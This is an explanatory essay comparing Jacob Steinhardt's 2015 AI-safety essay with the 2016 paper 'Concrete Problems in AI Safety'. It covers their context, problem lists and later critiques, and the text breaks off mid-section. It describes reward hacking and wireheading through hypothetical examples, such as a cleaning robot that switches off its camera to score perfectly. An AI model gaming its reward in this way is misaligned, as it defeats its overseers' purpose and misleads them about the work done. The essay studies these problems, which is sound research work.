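# Jacob Steinhardt's 2015 essay on AI safety and the 2016 paper "Concrete Problems in AI Safety"

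## The essay of June 2015 and the ideas it assumes

*Long-Term and Short-Term Challenges to Ensuring the Safety of AI Systems* is an essay that Jacob Steinhardt, then a PhD student in computer science at Stanford University, posted on his blog on 24 June 2015. In it he asks what could go wrong as artificial intelligence (AI) grows more capable, and which research could already lower the risk. He wrote mainly for colleagues in machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn tasks from examples or from trial and error instead of following hand-written rules. A year later he and five other researchers, four of them at Google Brain or OpenAI, wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), a far better-known list of safety problems. They credit the essay with inspiring parts of the paper.

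### The setting in 2015

By the middle of 2015 the dangers of AI had become a public topic. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, had argued in his 2014 bestseller *Superintelligence* that machines might pass quickly from roughly human intelligence to something far beyond it, and that such a machine could cause human extinction if it had the wrong objectives. Elon Musk had given ten million dollars to the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a volunteer-run organisation in Boston, to distribute as research grants. The sum was large for the field. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making project that grew out of the charity evaluator GiveWell, surveyed the area that August in *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) and put the yearly budget of Bostrom's institute at about a million dollars. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute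 (MIRI), a nonprofit that does mathematical work on the safety of smarter-than-human machines, had roughly the same budget. FLI's call for proposals drew over 300 applications, requesting nearly $100 million in total.

Machine learning researchers' views on this were less clear. In *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, on his blog Slate Star Codex, Scott Alexander wrote that around 2007 people told him only internet crackpots believed in the danger. Once Bill Gates, Stephen Hawking and Musk had spoken up, people told him that no real expert did. Steinhardt could answer as a researcher in the field. He says at the start that he is setting out his views in the hope that other researchers will set out theirs, and near the end he asks for more argument "especially from academics with expertise in machine learning and AI".

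Steinhardt already knew people who worried about AI risk, though. He and Dario Amodei, who then worked at Baidu's AI lab in Silicon Valley, were scientific advisers to Open Philanthropy. In 2013 they had gone with Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of GiveWell, to discuss MIRI's strategy with its staff. Karnofsky read a draft of the essay, as did Paul Christiano, who would co-write the 2016 paper; Percy Liang, a machine learning researcher with whom Steinhardt wrote a paper the following year; Nate Soares of MIRI; Luke Muehlhauser, MIRI's former executive director, by then an analyst at GiveWell; and Nick Beckstead and Howie Lempel.

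These ties bear on how much weight to give to agreement between the documents of that summer. The essay is among the sources of Open Philanthropy's August report, which repeats several of Steinhardt's arguments in nearly his words, so the two do not amount to independent verdicts. (One sentence that the report quotes in part also helps to authenticate a copy of the English text on the Chinese programming site CSDN, below a translation: the quoted words match exactly.)

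Two groups had published research agendas before Steinhardt's essay. MIRI's, by Soares and Benja Fallenstein, concentrates on problems that would remain even in simplified settings, such as with unlimited computing power or easily specified goals, in the hope that the answers would later carry over to messier cases. FLI's, by the computer scientist Stuart Russell with Daniel Dewey and Max Tegmark, is broader and ranges from economics, law and philosophy to computer security and formal methods. Steinhardt calls both a big step in the right direction but adds that he does not necessarily endorse either. He wants everyone, including MIRI and FLI, to justify their choice of problems.

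Steinhardt does not spell out his reservations, but the 2013 meeting suggests where he and MIRI might have disagreed. In the transcript (Open Philanthropy, 2013), MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky doubts that anyone could take a powerful cognitive engine "built of arbitrary stuff" and get a friendly AI out of it. He thinks the builders would need to aim for friendliness from the start. In his essay, Steinhardt starts from that kind of system, the statistical models his colleagues were already building, and looks for what could be fixed.

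### Terms the essay takes for granted

A spam filter illustrates most of the vocabulary. Someone collects 10,000 old emails and labels each one as junk or genuine. A training algorithm then adjusts the numbers in a formula, called parameters, so that the formula's output agrees with the labels as often as possible. The finished formula is the trained model. Nobody has written a rule such as "reject anything about lottery winnings", so if the model rejects such mail, the reason lies somewhere in its parameters, and many models in 2015 had hundreds of thousands of them.

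The objective function is the quantity that the algorithm pushes up or down. For the filter it could be the share of emails that the model gets wrong:

error = (number of emails where output and label differ) / 10,000

(In practice the algorithm minimises a smoother stand-in for this count, because the count itself doesn't indicate which way to adjust each parameter.) Suppose filter A makes 300 mistakes, of which 50 are genuine emails thrown away, and filter B makes 400, of which only 5 are genuine emails thrown away. A is better by the formula above, at 0.03 against 0.04. But if a lost genuine email counts ten times as much as a piece of junk that slips through, A's total becomes 50 × 10 + 250 = 750 and B's becomes 5 × 10 + 395 = 445, so B is better. The result changed only because the objective did, and a person had to choose that objective.

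The training distribution is the mix of cases from which the examples come, or more exactly the probability of each kind of case. If the 10,000 emails all came from one English-speaking office, that office's mail is the training distribution. A hospital in Lisbon that installs the filter will give it emails from a different distribution.

Reinforcement learning uses no labels. A system, usually called an agent, acts in an environment and receives a number, the reward, after its actions. Training changes how the agent acts to increase its total reward over time. Amodei and colleagues use the example of a robot that is rewarded only for moving a box across a room. If a vase of water is in the way, the robot will probably knock it over, because the reward doesn't depend on the vase. The total reward has the same role here as the error rate had for the filter. Steinhardt uses an AI's "values"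 to mean much the same thing, the goal or utility function on which the system acts.

He also defines three grades of AI. "AI" is technology that can carry out tasks with limited or no human guidance. "Advanced AI" performs tasks substantially more complex and general than anything possible in 2015, so it includes the large language models of the 2020s. "Highly capable AI" outperforms humans in all or almost all domains. Only some of his arguments assume highly capable AI.

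### The plan of the essay

| Part | What Steinhardt puts there |
|---|---|
| Two questions | Does AI deserve the engineering care that a bridge gets? (Yes, even in the short term.) Does it need precautions beyond that? (Probably yes, in the long term.) |
| Four defects of learned models | Opaque; monolithic; fragile; poorly understood |
| Five routes to global catastrophe | Cyber-attacks; autonomous weapons; mis-optimization (a powerful system with too narrow a goal); unemployment; opaque systems |
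| Four reasons why control is hard | Agent-like behaviour; capabilities that may change rapidly; an open-ended domain; knowledge comes more easily to a system than values |
| Five research directions | Value learning; weakly supervised learning; formal specification and verification; transparency; strategic assessment and planning |

The two questions need different kinds of evidence. For the first, Steinhardt only has to point to existing models. He expects other researchers to agree that the four defects are real. He says that people in the field often write good software, but that the statistical models it produces lack a mature engineering method. Someone who finds talk of superintelligence silly could still accept this entire half of the essay.

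The second question is harder, and his yes is tentative. He counts only risks that could materially affect a large fraction of the earth's population. In his view, an AI system that harms a few people is a legal liability and perhaps no reason for a major effort. He then argues that there are many routes to large-scale harm, each of which seems unlikely but not implausible, and that the total risk may still be large. He gives no figure, but five independent risks of 2% each, for example, would give about a 10% chance that at least one comes true (1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 0.096). The risks are probably not independent, since a system that nobody can interpret is also one whose narrow goal nobody would notice, so the total could be somewhat lower.

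He also uses the list to suggest that several "near-misses" may point to an underlying principle that makes AI risky. Based on the list alone, this seems to me the weaker argument, because anyone who looks for ways a technology could go wrong will find several. It is stronger when combined with the four reasons why control is hard, since those are candidates for the principle.

Among the essay's research directions, value learning and weakly supervised learning address the worry that values are harder to acquire than knowledge. Formal specification addresses the open-ended domain, transparency addresses opacity, and strategic assessment covers cyber-attacks and unemployment. Fragility, a model's tendency to fail when its inputs change, has no research direction of its own, although Steinhardt says earlier that research on the four defects, including this one, would be particularly valuable.

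Steinhardt credits earlier writers for several of his arguments. He traces the idea that AI capabilities could improve rapidly to the mathematician I. J. Good, writing in 1965, and the best-known example of a machine that pursues a narrow goal, one that makes paperclips, to Bostrom. Stephen Omohundro had argued in 2008 that advanced agents would develop certain drives under almost any values. Steinhardt mostly takes worries raised by philosophers and futurists and restates them as problems about labels, distributions and objectives, which machine learning researchers could study experimentally.

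### Whether it was too early to worry

Steinhardt raises the most common objection, that it seems early to worry about such risks and the discussion would go better after the field had advanced. He finds this "quite reasonable in the abstract", but replies that in this case researchers already understand at least some of the risks reasonably well, and that some will materialise even in the medium term. He adds that there is sensible research to do now, much of which would make existing systems more usable whatever happens later. He writes that he does not expect machines to soon outperform people in essentially every domain.

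People meant different things by "too early", and the reply works better against some of them than others. Readers of Slate Star Codex compared AI risk with computer hacking. If Alan Turing had tried to solve hacking in 1945, he might have advised people to lock their punch cards away from German spies. On this view, early work is futile because nobody yet knows what the problem looks like. The analogy fails for the four defects, since anyone in 2015 could train a model and watch it break. It largely holds for mis-optimization by a highly capable AI, because nobody had such a system to experiment on, and a method that works on small models might turn out to be useless for it.

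Open Philanthropy considered the objection that early work might be redundant. If the largest risks are probably a couple of decades away, other people may do the most important work when the danger is closer and easier to understand, and early efforts will have been wasted or inefficient. It replied partly that the dates are uncertain. In a survey that Bostrom had helped to run, many researchers gave a 10% chance that machines would be able to do most human professions within ten years. Open Philanthropy had not vetted those judgments and was highly uncertain how much weight their details deserved, but it took them to suggest that very powerful AI could exist relatively soon. It also argued that a mature research effort takes years to build, which holds even if the dates are wrong. Eight weeks after the essay, in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Jacob Steinhardt, August 19, 2015*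 (2015), Muehlhauser similarly asked Steinhardt whether some computer security research looks unimportant in the near term but might take decades and so ought to start early. Steinhardt's main candidate was the problem of stating formally what a complex system must do in the real world.

The objection persisted. Ariel Conn of FLI watched all four White House symposia on AI in the summer of 2016, and she remarks in *Transcript* (Conn 2016) on how often researchers insisted that the talks should cover only short-term issues.

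Steinhardt does not address one difficulty with his reply. If safety research also makes products better, companies have a reason to fund it, and a researcher who moves into the area out of concern for the long term may add little. He does observe that very little work was going into the defects compared with extending capabilities. That was true in 2015, but it leaves open whether commercial pressure would close the gap later. The answer could easily differ from one problem to the next.

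### Three fates for a problem

Steinhardt uses "program of research" for something that people could start. In 2026 we can apply a stricter standard. A problem counts here as a research program if it has its own methods and tests, several groups work on it, and those groups were still producing results in 2025 and 2026. It counts as absorbed if the work continues under another name or as one part of building models in general. It counts as stalled if researchers proposed methods and tried them on small cases, but few people extend or use those methods today.

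The evidence has to be work on the problems, not new lists of them. Steinhardt, by then at UC Berkeley, helped write another list six years after the essay. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) presents four problems "ready for research", including withstanding hazards and steering machine learning systems. When an old problem appears on such a list, it shows that some researchers still thought it open, but not whether anyone then solved part of it.

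It can be hard to tell a research program from an absorbed problem, but checking whether researchers are still building tests for the problem usually settles it. Suppose a model copes better with unfamiliar inputs because a company trained it on more data, and nobody was specifically studying unfamiliar inputs. The problem has then shrunk and the research has been absorbed, even if the improvement is large. If other groups keep building tests to find where such models still fail, and design methods against those tests, there is a research program as well. Part of an item on Steinhardt's list can also thrive while another part is abandoned, and each part then needs its own verdict. "Stalled" describes only the work on a problem, which may or may not still be important. Researchers may have dropped it because it was badly posed, because it was too hard, or because the systems that made it urgent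 went out of use.

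## How closely the 2016 list follows the essay

Steinhardt organised his essay differently from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, whose list includes wrong objectives, reward hacking, scalable oversight and distributional shift. Distributional shift matches the essay closely, some of the other problems have loose counterparts there, and reward hacking doesn't appear at all. Steinhardt treats lack of transparency as a defect of existing models and greater transparency as a research direction, but the 2016 paper has only one line on the subject.

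### The five problems of 2016

Amodei and colleagues write about accidents, by which they mean unintended and harmful behaviour that may emerge when people design real-world AI systems badly. Somebody had a task in mind, perhaps only informally, and the system they built for it did something harmful that they hadn't expected. There are three sources of accidents in the paper:

- The objective function is wrong, so that even a system that learned perfectly from unlimited data would do harm.
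- The objective is right but too expensive to check often, for instance because somebody has to ask a person each time. The system has to guess between checks and sometimes guesses wrong.
- The learning process is faulty. The objective is right, but the system had too little data, badly chosen data or a model too simple for the job.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" groups its five problems by their source. Side effects and reward hacking come from having the wrong objective, scalable oversight is needed when the objective is impractical to evaluate often, and safe exploration and distributional shift concern problems that arise from the learning process. The paper illustrates all five with an imaginary robot that cleans offices.

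Side effects come from what the objective leaves out, which is why the cleaning robot may break a vase, as may the robot that moves a box. The designer could add a penalty for broken vases, but the office also contains sockets, walls and furniture, and nobody can list every kind of damage in advance. The designer wants something like "clean the office, subject to common sense", and the second half is very hard to write as a formula. Amodei and colleagues expect side effects to be harmful on average, because people have usually arranged their surroundings more or less as they like them, so a random change is more likely to make things worse.

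Reward hacking means satisfying the formula in a way that defeats its purpose. Suppose the robot loses one point for every mess it can see. In an office with ten messes, its score is −10. It can raise the score to 0 by cleaning up all ten or by switching off its camera, which is much less work. The robot that broke the vase still cleaned the office, but a robot that switches off its camera gets a perfect score while leaving the office as dirty as before.

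Scalable oversight is the problem of keeping a system to an objective that takes people too much time or effort to evaluate often. The true objective might be how happy the user would be after spending a few hours inspecting the office. Nobody can do that for every training attempt, so designers rely on signals that are easier to check, such as visible dirt. In Conn's transcript, Amodei explains the difficulty to Seth Baum, director of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, using the example of a robot that has to decide what to throw away. It could ask the owner about every object, but then the owner might as well clean the room. If it guesses, it has to know that a ticket for yesterday's concert is rubbish and a ticket for tomorrow's is valuable.

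An agent that learns by trial and error sometimes has to try things without knowing what will happen, and safe exploration means doing this without disasters. The robot should experiment with ways of mopping, but it shouldn't put a wet mop into an electrical outlet. A bad experiment in a video game loses the agent some points, while a robot helicopter that experiments badly may crash and never fly again.

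Distributional shift is a difference between the inputs a model was trained on and those it receives in use. A cleaning robot trained on factory floors, for example, may use chemicals that are too harsh for an office. Amodei and colleagues call the training distribution p₀ and the distribution in use p\*, and they assume that designers have many labelled examples from p₀ and few or none from p\*. They want the model to often perform well on p\*, and to detect when it is performing badly so that it can act cautiously or ask a person. They want this detection partly because some of them had seen speech recognisers trained on clean recordings get noisy ones wrong with high confidence.

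### Looking for the five in the essay

| Problem in the 2016 paper | Nearest passage in the essay | How close |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong objective in general | "Mis-optimization": a powerful AI pursues too narrow a goal and harms people | Same idea, without detail |
| Side effects | No separate passage; the harm done by a narrow goal is the nearest thing | Absent as a problem of its own |
| Reward hacking | None | Absent |
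| Scalable oversight | Value learning and weakly supervised learning: what people say about their values contains systematic errors | Adjacent |
| Safe exploration | A remark that capabilities may change too fast for the usual trial and error | In the wording only |
| Distributional shift | "Fragile" and "poorly understood": models can fail badly when the distribution changes, and researchers can rarely tell when | Close |

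The essay and the paper also reason alike about distributional shift. Steinhardt writes that researchers know a model will work if they test it on the distribution it was trained on, but know very little beyond this. Amodei and colleagues make the same point using the software engineering idea of a contract, which states what a component will do under which conditions. They write that most machine learning systems come with an implicit contract that holds only if the training and test distributions are identical, which is hard to check and rarely true. One small difference is that Steinhardt wants researchers to be able to predict when a model will work, while Amodei and colleagues also want the model to recognise when it is failing.

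One of Steinhardt's other interests ends up in the same section of the paper. Under weakly supervised learning he had asked for methods that are sure to recover hidden quantities from indirect observations, under assumptions that researchers understand well. Amodei and colleagues give an example of such a result. Suppose a model predicts a number y from a list of inputs x by a weighted sum, so that

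y = ⟨w\*, x⟩ + v

where w\* is the list of true weights and v is noise. If one assumes only that the noise averages to zero for any given x, and nothing else about its shape, that is already enough to determine w\*. The weights stay the best ones, in terms of squared error, even if the distribution of x changes completely. A model of which one specifies only a part can therefore be safer under shift than one that depends on a full and probably wrong description of the world. The section also cites a 2016 paper by Steinhardt and Percy Liang, his doctoral adviser, on estimating a model's error rate without any labels. It seems likely that Steinhardt had a large hand in this part, though the paper does not record who wrote what.

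On mis-optimization, Steinhardt's essay imagines a highly capable AI that has acquired a lot of power and pursues too narrow a goal, while "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" uses a cleaning robot that has almost no power but whose goal is narrow in the same way. Amodei told Baum that the scenarios Bostrom describes look to him like side effects, reward hacking and the rest in a system more powerful than humans. On that reading, Steinhardt's paragraph already contains the problem of side effects in its most extreme form. But Steinhardt doesn't break down the ways a goal can go wrong, and a student who read the paragraph in 2015 would not have known how to start working on the problem. The paper's vase example suggests a first experiment, which is to build a small simulated room with some vases in it.

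Steinhardt's remark about trial and error resembles safe exploration but describes a different problem. He worries that an AI's abilities may grow too quickly for engineers to build it, watch it fail and fix it, as they do with other technology. Safe exploration is about trials the AI itself makes.

Scalable oversight is closer to Steinhardt's concern, and easy to confuse with it. Suppose a robot has to sort 1,000 objects into rubbish and property. In the 2016 version, a person can check only 50 of them, each check is correct, and the robot has to work out the other 950. More money for checking would shrink the problem. In Steinhardt's version, people label all 1,000 objects but consistently mark old letters as rubbish, and later wish they had kept them. Another 1,000 labels wouldn't help, because they would repeat the same mistake. Amodei and colleagues mention weakly supervised learning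 as another way to reduce the need for human checking. Instead of labelling each word, for example, a user might give the system an overall statistic, such as that sentences contain at least one noun on average. They allow that such hints may be noisy, but they don't discuss people who are mistaken about what they value.

The problems missing from the essay all involve reinforcement learning. Steinhardt mentions it only in the phrase "inverse reinforcement learning", which means working out an agent's goals from its behaviour. He otherwise writes as a statistician, about parameters, labels and distributions. Side effects, reward hacking and safe exploration concern systems that act and collect reward, and Amodei and colleagues remark that some of their problems only make sense in that setting. They list three trends that make safety work more urgent: the growing promise of reinforcement learning,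 more complex agents and environments, and greater autonomy. Amodei told Baum in August 2016 that he had become particularly interested in reinforcement learning in the last year. The essay and the paper are roughly a year apart, so the list may have changed largely because he and his colleagues were thinking about a different technology.

### What the paper did with the rest of the essay

| Item in the essay | Where it is in the 2016 paper |
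|---|---|
| Opaque models; transparency | One line among related problems |
| Monolithic models | Part of the discussion of contracts |
| Fragile and poorly understood models | A full section, on distributional shift |
| Cyber-attacks; autonomous weapons | One line, on abuse |
| Unemployment | One line, on policy |
| Mis-optimization | Two full sections, on side effects and reward hacking |
| Value learning | Scattered over the sections on side effects, reward hacking and safe exploration |
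| Weakly supervised learning | An alternative approach to scalable oversight |
| Formal specification and verification | Brief mentions |
| Strategic assessment and planning | Gone, apart from the line on policy |

The single line on transparency is surprising given who wrote the paper. Chris Olah, joint first author with Amodei, had made his name by visualizing what happens inside neural networks (models that pass their input through many layers of simple calculations), and the line cites one of his posts. Amodei and colleagues write that transparency and the other related problems have "both urgency and great promise". The most likely explanation is the paper's scope. A model's opacity can keep people from seeing an accident coming, but it isn't itself an accident in the paper's sense. A year later Amodei named transparency as one of two areas where he wanted more work, according to a blogger's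 summary, *Conversation with Dario Amodei* (2017). The other was adversarial examples, which are inputs chosen to make a model fail. Transparency also comes up inside the five problems. Amodei and colleagues suggest that an agent that rarely gets its true reward would have a reason to be open with people, because it needs as much easily obtained feedback as it can get.

Misuse lost more detail between the essay and the paper. Steinhardt gives cyber-attacks a long paragraph, describing how a small group might take over internet-connected cars and use them as weapons. The paper reduces this to a question about how to prevent people from using machine learning to attack or harm others. A footnote separates abuse of machine learning, such as training a "smart hacker" to break into websites, from security, which covers attacks on machine learning such as fooling someone else's face recognition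 system. Steinhardt's cyber-attacks would count as abuse.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" mentions formal specification and verification, the attempt to state mathematically what a system must do and then prove that it does, in several places but gives it no section of its own. Amodei and colleagues suggest verifying parts of a system to prevent some kinds of reward hacking. They praise engineers who verified collision-avoidance software for American aircraft, but add that such proofs are often not feasible for modern machine learning. Their discussion of contracts cites a 2015 talk by Liang, "On the Elusiveness of a Specification for AI", which is close to Steinhardt's own complaint.

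"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" treats value learning as a tool for solving other problems, and mentions it so briefly in each place that a reader could miss it. The paper suggests inverse reinforcement learning as a way to avoid dangerous exploration by copying an expert, and to set a reward function before the agent can interfere with it. It mentions a version in which a human and a machine cooperate under side effects. For Steinhardt, learning values was the first research direction, and a response to what he thought was a fundamental asymmetry between values and knowledge.

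"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" leaves out almost all of the strategic assessment that Steinhardt called for. He wanted researchers to map out specific risks, forecast unemployment and conduct thought experiments about advanced AI. Amodei and colleagues saw little value in such thought experiments. They describe the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's work as more philosophical than their own, and they say that arguments about superintelligence can become needlessly speculative.

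Amodei and colleagues also dropped Steinhardt's threshold of global catastrophe. They call small accidents a very concrete threat, worth preventing both for the harm itself and for the loss of trust in automated systems that would follow. They find the risk of larger accidents harder to gauge. So the paper mainly continues the half of the essay in which Steinhardt asks whether AI gets the care that engineers give a bridge. The paper's first citation of the essay supports a related point, that accidents happen in almost every branch of engineering but may matter particularly in AI.

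### How much the paper owes to the essay

Near its end, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" says that informal posts about safety by two of its authors "provided inspiration for parts of the present document". The posts are Steinhardt's essay and Paul Christiano's blog *AI Control*. A footnote traces part of the section on scalable oversight to Christiano's blog, but the paper doesn't say which parts the essay inspired.

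Comparing the references gives little help. Of the twenty works in the essay's bibliography, five are also among the 170 in the paper:

- an article by D. Sculley and colleagues on the hidden maintenance costs of machine learning systems
- Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell's paper on inverse reinforcement learning
- *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence* (2015), the Future of Life Institute's agenda
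- Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee's book on automation and prosperity
- a chapter by Eliezer Yudkowsky on AI as a global risk

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" uses only the articles by Sculley's group and by Ng and Russell for technical points, and cites the other three as background. Steinhardt supported his points about fragility and generalisation with three technical works, on adapting classifiers to new domains, on transfer learning and on robust optimisation. The 2016 paper cites none of them, although the two texts agree most on distributional shift. Its section on that topic apparently draws on different literature.

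The relations between the people matter more. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Chris Olah, Dario Amodei, and Jacob Steinhardt* (2015) records two meetings with Holden Karnofsky, on 21 March and 28 April 2015, the second of them eight weeks before Steinhardt posted his essay. Its *A conversation with Paul Christiano* (2015) records an interview by Nick Beckstead, of the same organisation, on 2 May. Four of the paper's six authors had therefore discussed the field with the same funder before the essay appeared, and the essay and the paper both thank Karnofsky and Beckstead.

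A good deal in the notes of the spring meetings reappears later. The three researchers said that most work in machine learning aims at accuracy, and much less at fairness, transparency and calibration. A model is calibrated if its confidence is accurate, so that about 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence are true. They observed that these goals are harder to study because they depend on a whole set of predictions, while accuracy can be scored one prediction at a time. Steinhardt was already asking how to estimate a model's parameters reliably with looser supervision. Amodei was working on speech recognition, and reported that the best systems got 6–7% of words wrong in clean recordings and about 30% in noisy ones. That gap gave him a reason to worry about distributional shift apart from the essay.

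Reward hacking and side effects are missing from these notes too. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" credits Stuart Armstrong of the Future of Humanity Institute with discussing side effects informally in a 2012 post, under the name "low impact agents". It presents reward hacking as a generalisation of wireheading, in which an agent tampers with the device or program that computes its reward. It cites work on wireheading by Daniel Dewey, Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau, Roman Yampolskiy, and Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter. It refers to two existing surveys of safe exploration and calls it arguably the most studied of the five problems. Its treatment of scalable oversight relies heavily on a post by Christiano about semi-supervised reinforcement learning, in which an agent sees its reward for only a small fraction of its attempts but is evaluated on all of them.

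Amodei does not mention the essay in Conn's transcript. He says he had found existing research on the various problems scattered across parts of the literature that had little connection to one another, and he wanted a combined review and agenda. He told Robert Wiblin (2017), in *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world*, that he and his co-authors had all thought a little about the problem and decided to write down their ideas together. This fits the rest of the evidence. Steinhardt's essay is the best written record of what one member of the group thought in 2015, and it plausibly influenced the section on distributional shift and the comparison with ordinary engineering. But the 2016 list is not an expanded version of the essay, since at least three of the five problems came from other sources.

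### Why accidents, and why experiments

Amodei and colleagues say that they strongly support work on privacy, security, fairness, economics and policy, and that they are adding another class of problem, accidents. They don't explain why this class excludes misuse, but the definition of an accident suggests a reason. When a criminal trains a system to break into websites and it succeeds, the system has done what its designer wanted, so there is nothing for a better objective or better training data to correct. Amodei did think misuse was important, and told Wiblin that even if people managed to make a very powerful AI safe, a disturbed individual, an organisation or a state might still use it for the wrong ends.

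Two of the paper's authors, Olah and Amodei, have said more about its tone. Olah (2016) announced the paper on 22 June 2016 in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*. He wrote that earlier discussion had mostly been very hypothetical and speculative, and that concerns should have a basis in machine learning research. He called the five problems minor at present but important for future systems. Amodei had two audiences in mind. He thought that people who worried about AI risk wrote too abstractly, about utility functions and incentives, for anyone to act on what they wrote. He told Wiblin that many machine learning researchers, meanwhile, supposed that AI safety was about machines that would malevolently attack their creators, or were afraid of encouraging people who believed that. He wanted to offer these researchers research that had nothing to do with those fears.

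This is why each of the five problems comes with suggestions for experiments:

- For side effects, an agent would push a block through a room full of vases, arranged differently each time, without any instruction to avoid them.
- For reward hacking, researchers would build more realistic versions of Ring and Orseau's "delusion box", which lets an agent distort what it perceives so that its reward looks high.
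- For scalable oversight, an agent would learn a simple balancing task while seeing its reward on a random 10% of attempts, and researchers would check whether it learned nearly as fast as with all of them.
- For safe exploration, they propose a set of small environments with many different pitfalls that a clever agent could foresee.
- For distributional shift, the challenge is to train a speech recogniser on a standard set of recordings so that its confidence remains accurate on noisy and accented speech.

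Steinhardt's five directions have nothing as specific as this. He names areas and says why they matter, and leaves the experiments to the reader.

Amodei favors experiments because they give feedback. A researcher who tests an idea on a real system learns which part of the problem the idea captures and can try again, whereas long chains of argument can drift away from reality without anyone noticing. He told Baum that his disagreement with people who worried about extreme scenarios was mostly about tactics. Since nobody could experiment on a machine with general human-level intelligence, he thought researchers should work on problems with the same structure in today's systems and update their methods as the systems improve. For example, a photo app given an unfamiliar face would have an early form of the problem that a very powerful AI would have if it learned in a simulation and then had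 to act in the real world.

Lessons from small systems may not carry over to powerful ones. Amodei told Wiblin that the work might turn out to be mostly ordinary machine learning with no bearing on the final systems. He said he'd be content with that, because it would mean that nobody could have worked on safety so early anyway. That seems too easy an answer, because other early work might have been useful even if the five problems were the wrong ones. The field would then have spent its first years on them instead of on something better. Amodei also said that there were almost certainly dangers specific to powerful systems, but he was less confident that anyone could identify them. Steinhardt's essay includes a possible example, an AI whose capabilities change too quickly for engineers to learn from its mistakes. That problem can't be studied on a small scale in a room with vases, and "Concrete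 Problems in AI Safety" doesn't take it up.

Amodei also answered a question that Steinhardt had left open, which is why companies wouldn't do safety research without prompting if it improves their products. When asked about this in *Conversation with Dario Amodei* in 2017, he said that research on transparency and safety is difficult and brings more benefit in the long run than in the short run, so companies will tend to invest too little in it. He added that there were far more promising directions than researchers, so what people explored depended a lot on their interests. If that is right, a paper that makes a subject look interesting can do some good even where companies already have commercial reasons to do the research.

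"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" did interest people who had dismissed the subject before. Oren Etzioni, an AI researcher who had spoken out against long-term worries about AI, told a reporter that these were "the right people asking the right questions". In 1994 he and Daniel Weld had already called on the field to formalise Isaac Asimov's law that robots must not harm humans, in an article that the 2016 paper cites. Amodei thought that critics like Etzioni had mostly objected to the vagueness of the subject, and that the paper had met the objection by describing problems researchers could write papers about.

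### What a list of accidents leaves out

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024), Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Roel Dobbe object to the 2016 paper's framing. They analysed real incidents and concluded that the AI safety community's vocabulary captures a range of the problems that arise when people deploy AI. But they argue that understanding how systems and their safety mechanisms fail or succeed in real life requires a wider "socio-technical" framing, which also includes the people and institutions around a system.

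One of Amodei's examples illustrates the difference. In 2015 Google's photo app labelled black people as gorillas. Amodei explained to Baum that most of the people in its training photos were white, and that the model should have recognised that the images were unfamiliar and been careful about labelling them. This is a good diagnosis of the model, but it doesn't address why the company collected such one-sided photos, who decided that the app was ready, or what the people it insulted could do about it. None of the five problems covers a similar question that Baum raised in the same conversation, about who should be legally liable when a system causes harm that none of its makers intended.

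The word "accident" also implies that a system is judged against its designer's intentions. If a company's software does exactly what the company wants and other people suffer, that is not an accident. Steinhardt's essay is broader than "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" in this respect. He lists autonomous weapons and software that puts large numbers of people out of work, both of which can do great damage while working as intended.

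Amodei and colleagues could answer that they never claimed to cover everything. They name fairness, abuse and policy as separate problems, with references, and expect useful overlaps with their own. They also write that methods against side effects could not replace extensive testing or careful thought by each system's designers. Amodei defended specialisation when he spoke to Baum, saying he didn't mind if a large part of the field left social questions to others, as long as enough researchers took them up. And a model that could detect when its predictions were unreliable would have prevented the insult in the photo app, however badly the company was organised.

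This answers the charge that the technical problems are the wrong ones, but Raji and Dobbe don't quite make that charge, since they grant that the vocabulary fits many incidents. It is a weaker answer to the worry about attention. Researchers who take the list as a description of AI safety will look for the cause of an incident in the objective or the training data, and will tend to find it there. Safeguards have the same weakness, because a model's reports of its own uncertainty help only if somebody in the organisation has the time and authority to act on them.

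Later lists have moved somewhat closer to this view. In 2021, prompted in part by the arrival of large-scale models, Hendrycks and colleagues, including Steinhardt and John Schulman, who had both co-written the 2016 paper, replaced its five problems with four broader ones. Robustness, or withstanding hazards, covers distributional shift. Alignment, or steering systems, is the natural place for wrong objectives, reward hacking and oversight. Monitoring, or identifying hazards, is now a separate problem, whereas the 2016 paper made a model's ability to notice its own failures half of the definition of distributional shift. The fourth problem, reducing the hazards of deployment, has no equivalent among the original five.

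*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), which came out of an international conference held that April, goes further in the same direction. It divides research into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and monitoring and intervening once a system is in use. None of the problem names from 2016 is a main heading in either list. All five of the 2016 problems concerned how people build a model, but only one of the three Singapore headings does. The other two concern finding out how dangerous a model is and stepping in when it misbehaves.

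## Models that fail when their inputs change

In *Long-Term and Short-Term Challenges to Ensuring the Safety of AI Systems*, Steinhardt calls learned models both "fragile", because they can fail on unfamiliar inputs, and "poorly understood", because researchers can rarely predict when they will fail. A system can have one problem without the other. An old bridge with a posted 10-tonne limit is fragile, but drivers of heavier lorries know to avoid it. A bridge that carries every lorry for years and then collapses without warning may be stronger on average and still be more dangerous.

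Steinhardt's example of fragility comes from *Domain Adaptation for Statistical Classifiers* (2006) by Daumé and Marcu, who worked on programs that sort the people and things mentioned in a text into types, such as persons, organisations, places and weapons. He writes that such a classifier had 92% accuracy on one dataset and dropped to 58% on a superficially similar one. Both numbers are in the article, but they are the scores of two different models on the same test set of transcribed conversations. The model that scored 57.6% had learned only from news. Daumé and Marcu had designed the model that scored 92.1% to adapt from news to conversation. They don't report how well the news model did on news, so their results don't show how far its accuracy fell.

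The correct reading still supports Steinhardt, and in one respect more strongly. The news model learned from about 23,000 examples, but on conversations it did much worse than a model that learned from about 1,000 conversational examples, which got 81.2%. It even did worse than a program that answers "person" every time, which gets 77.8% because people in conversation mostly talk about "I", "me" and "my wife".

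Daumé and Marcu ran the same comparison on three other problems, with very different results:

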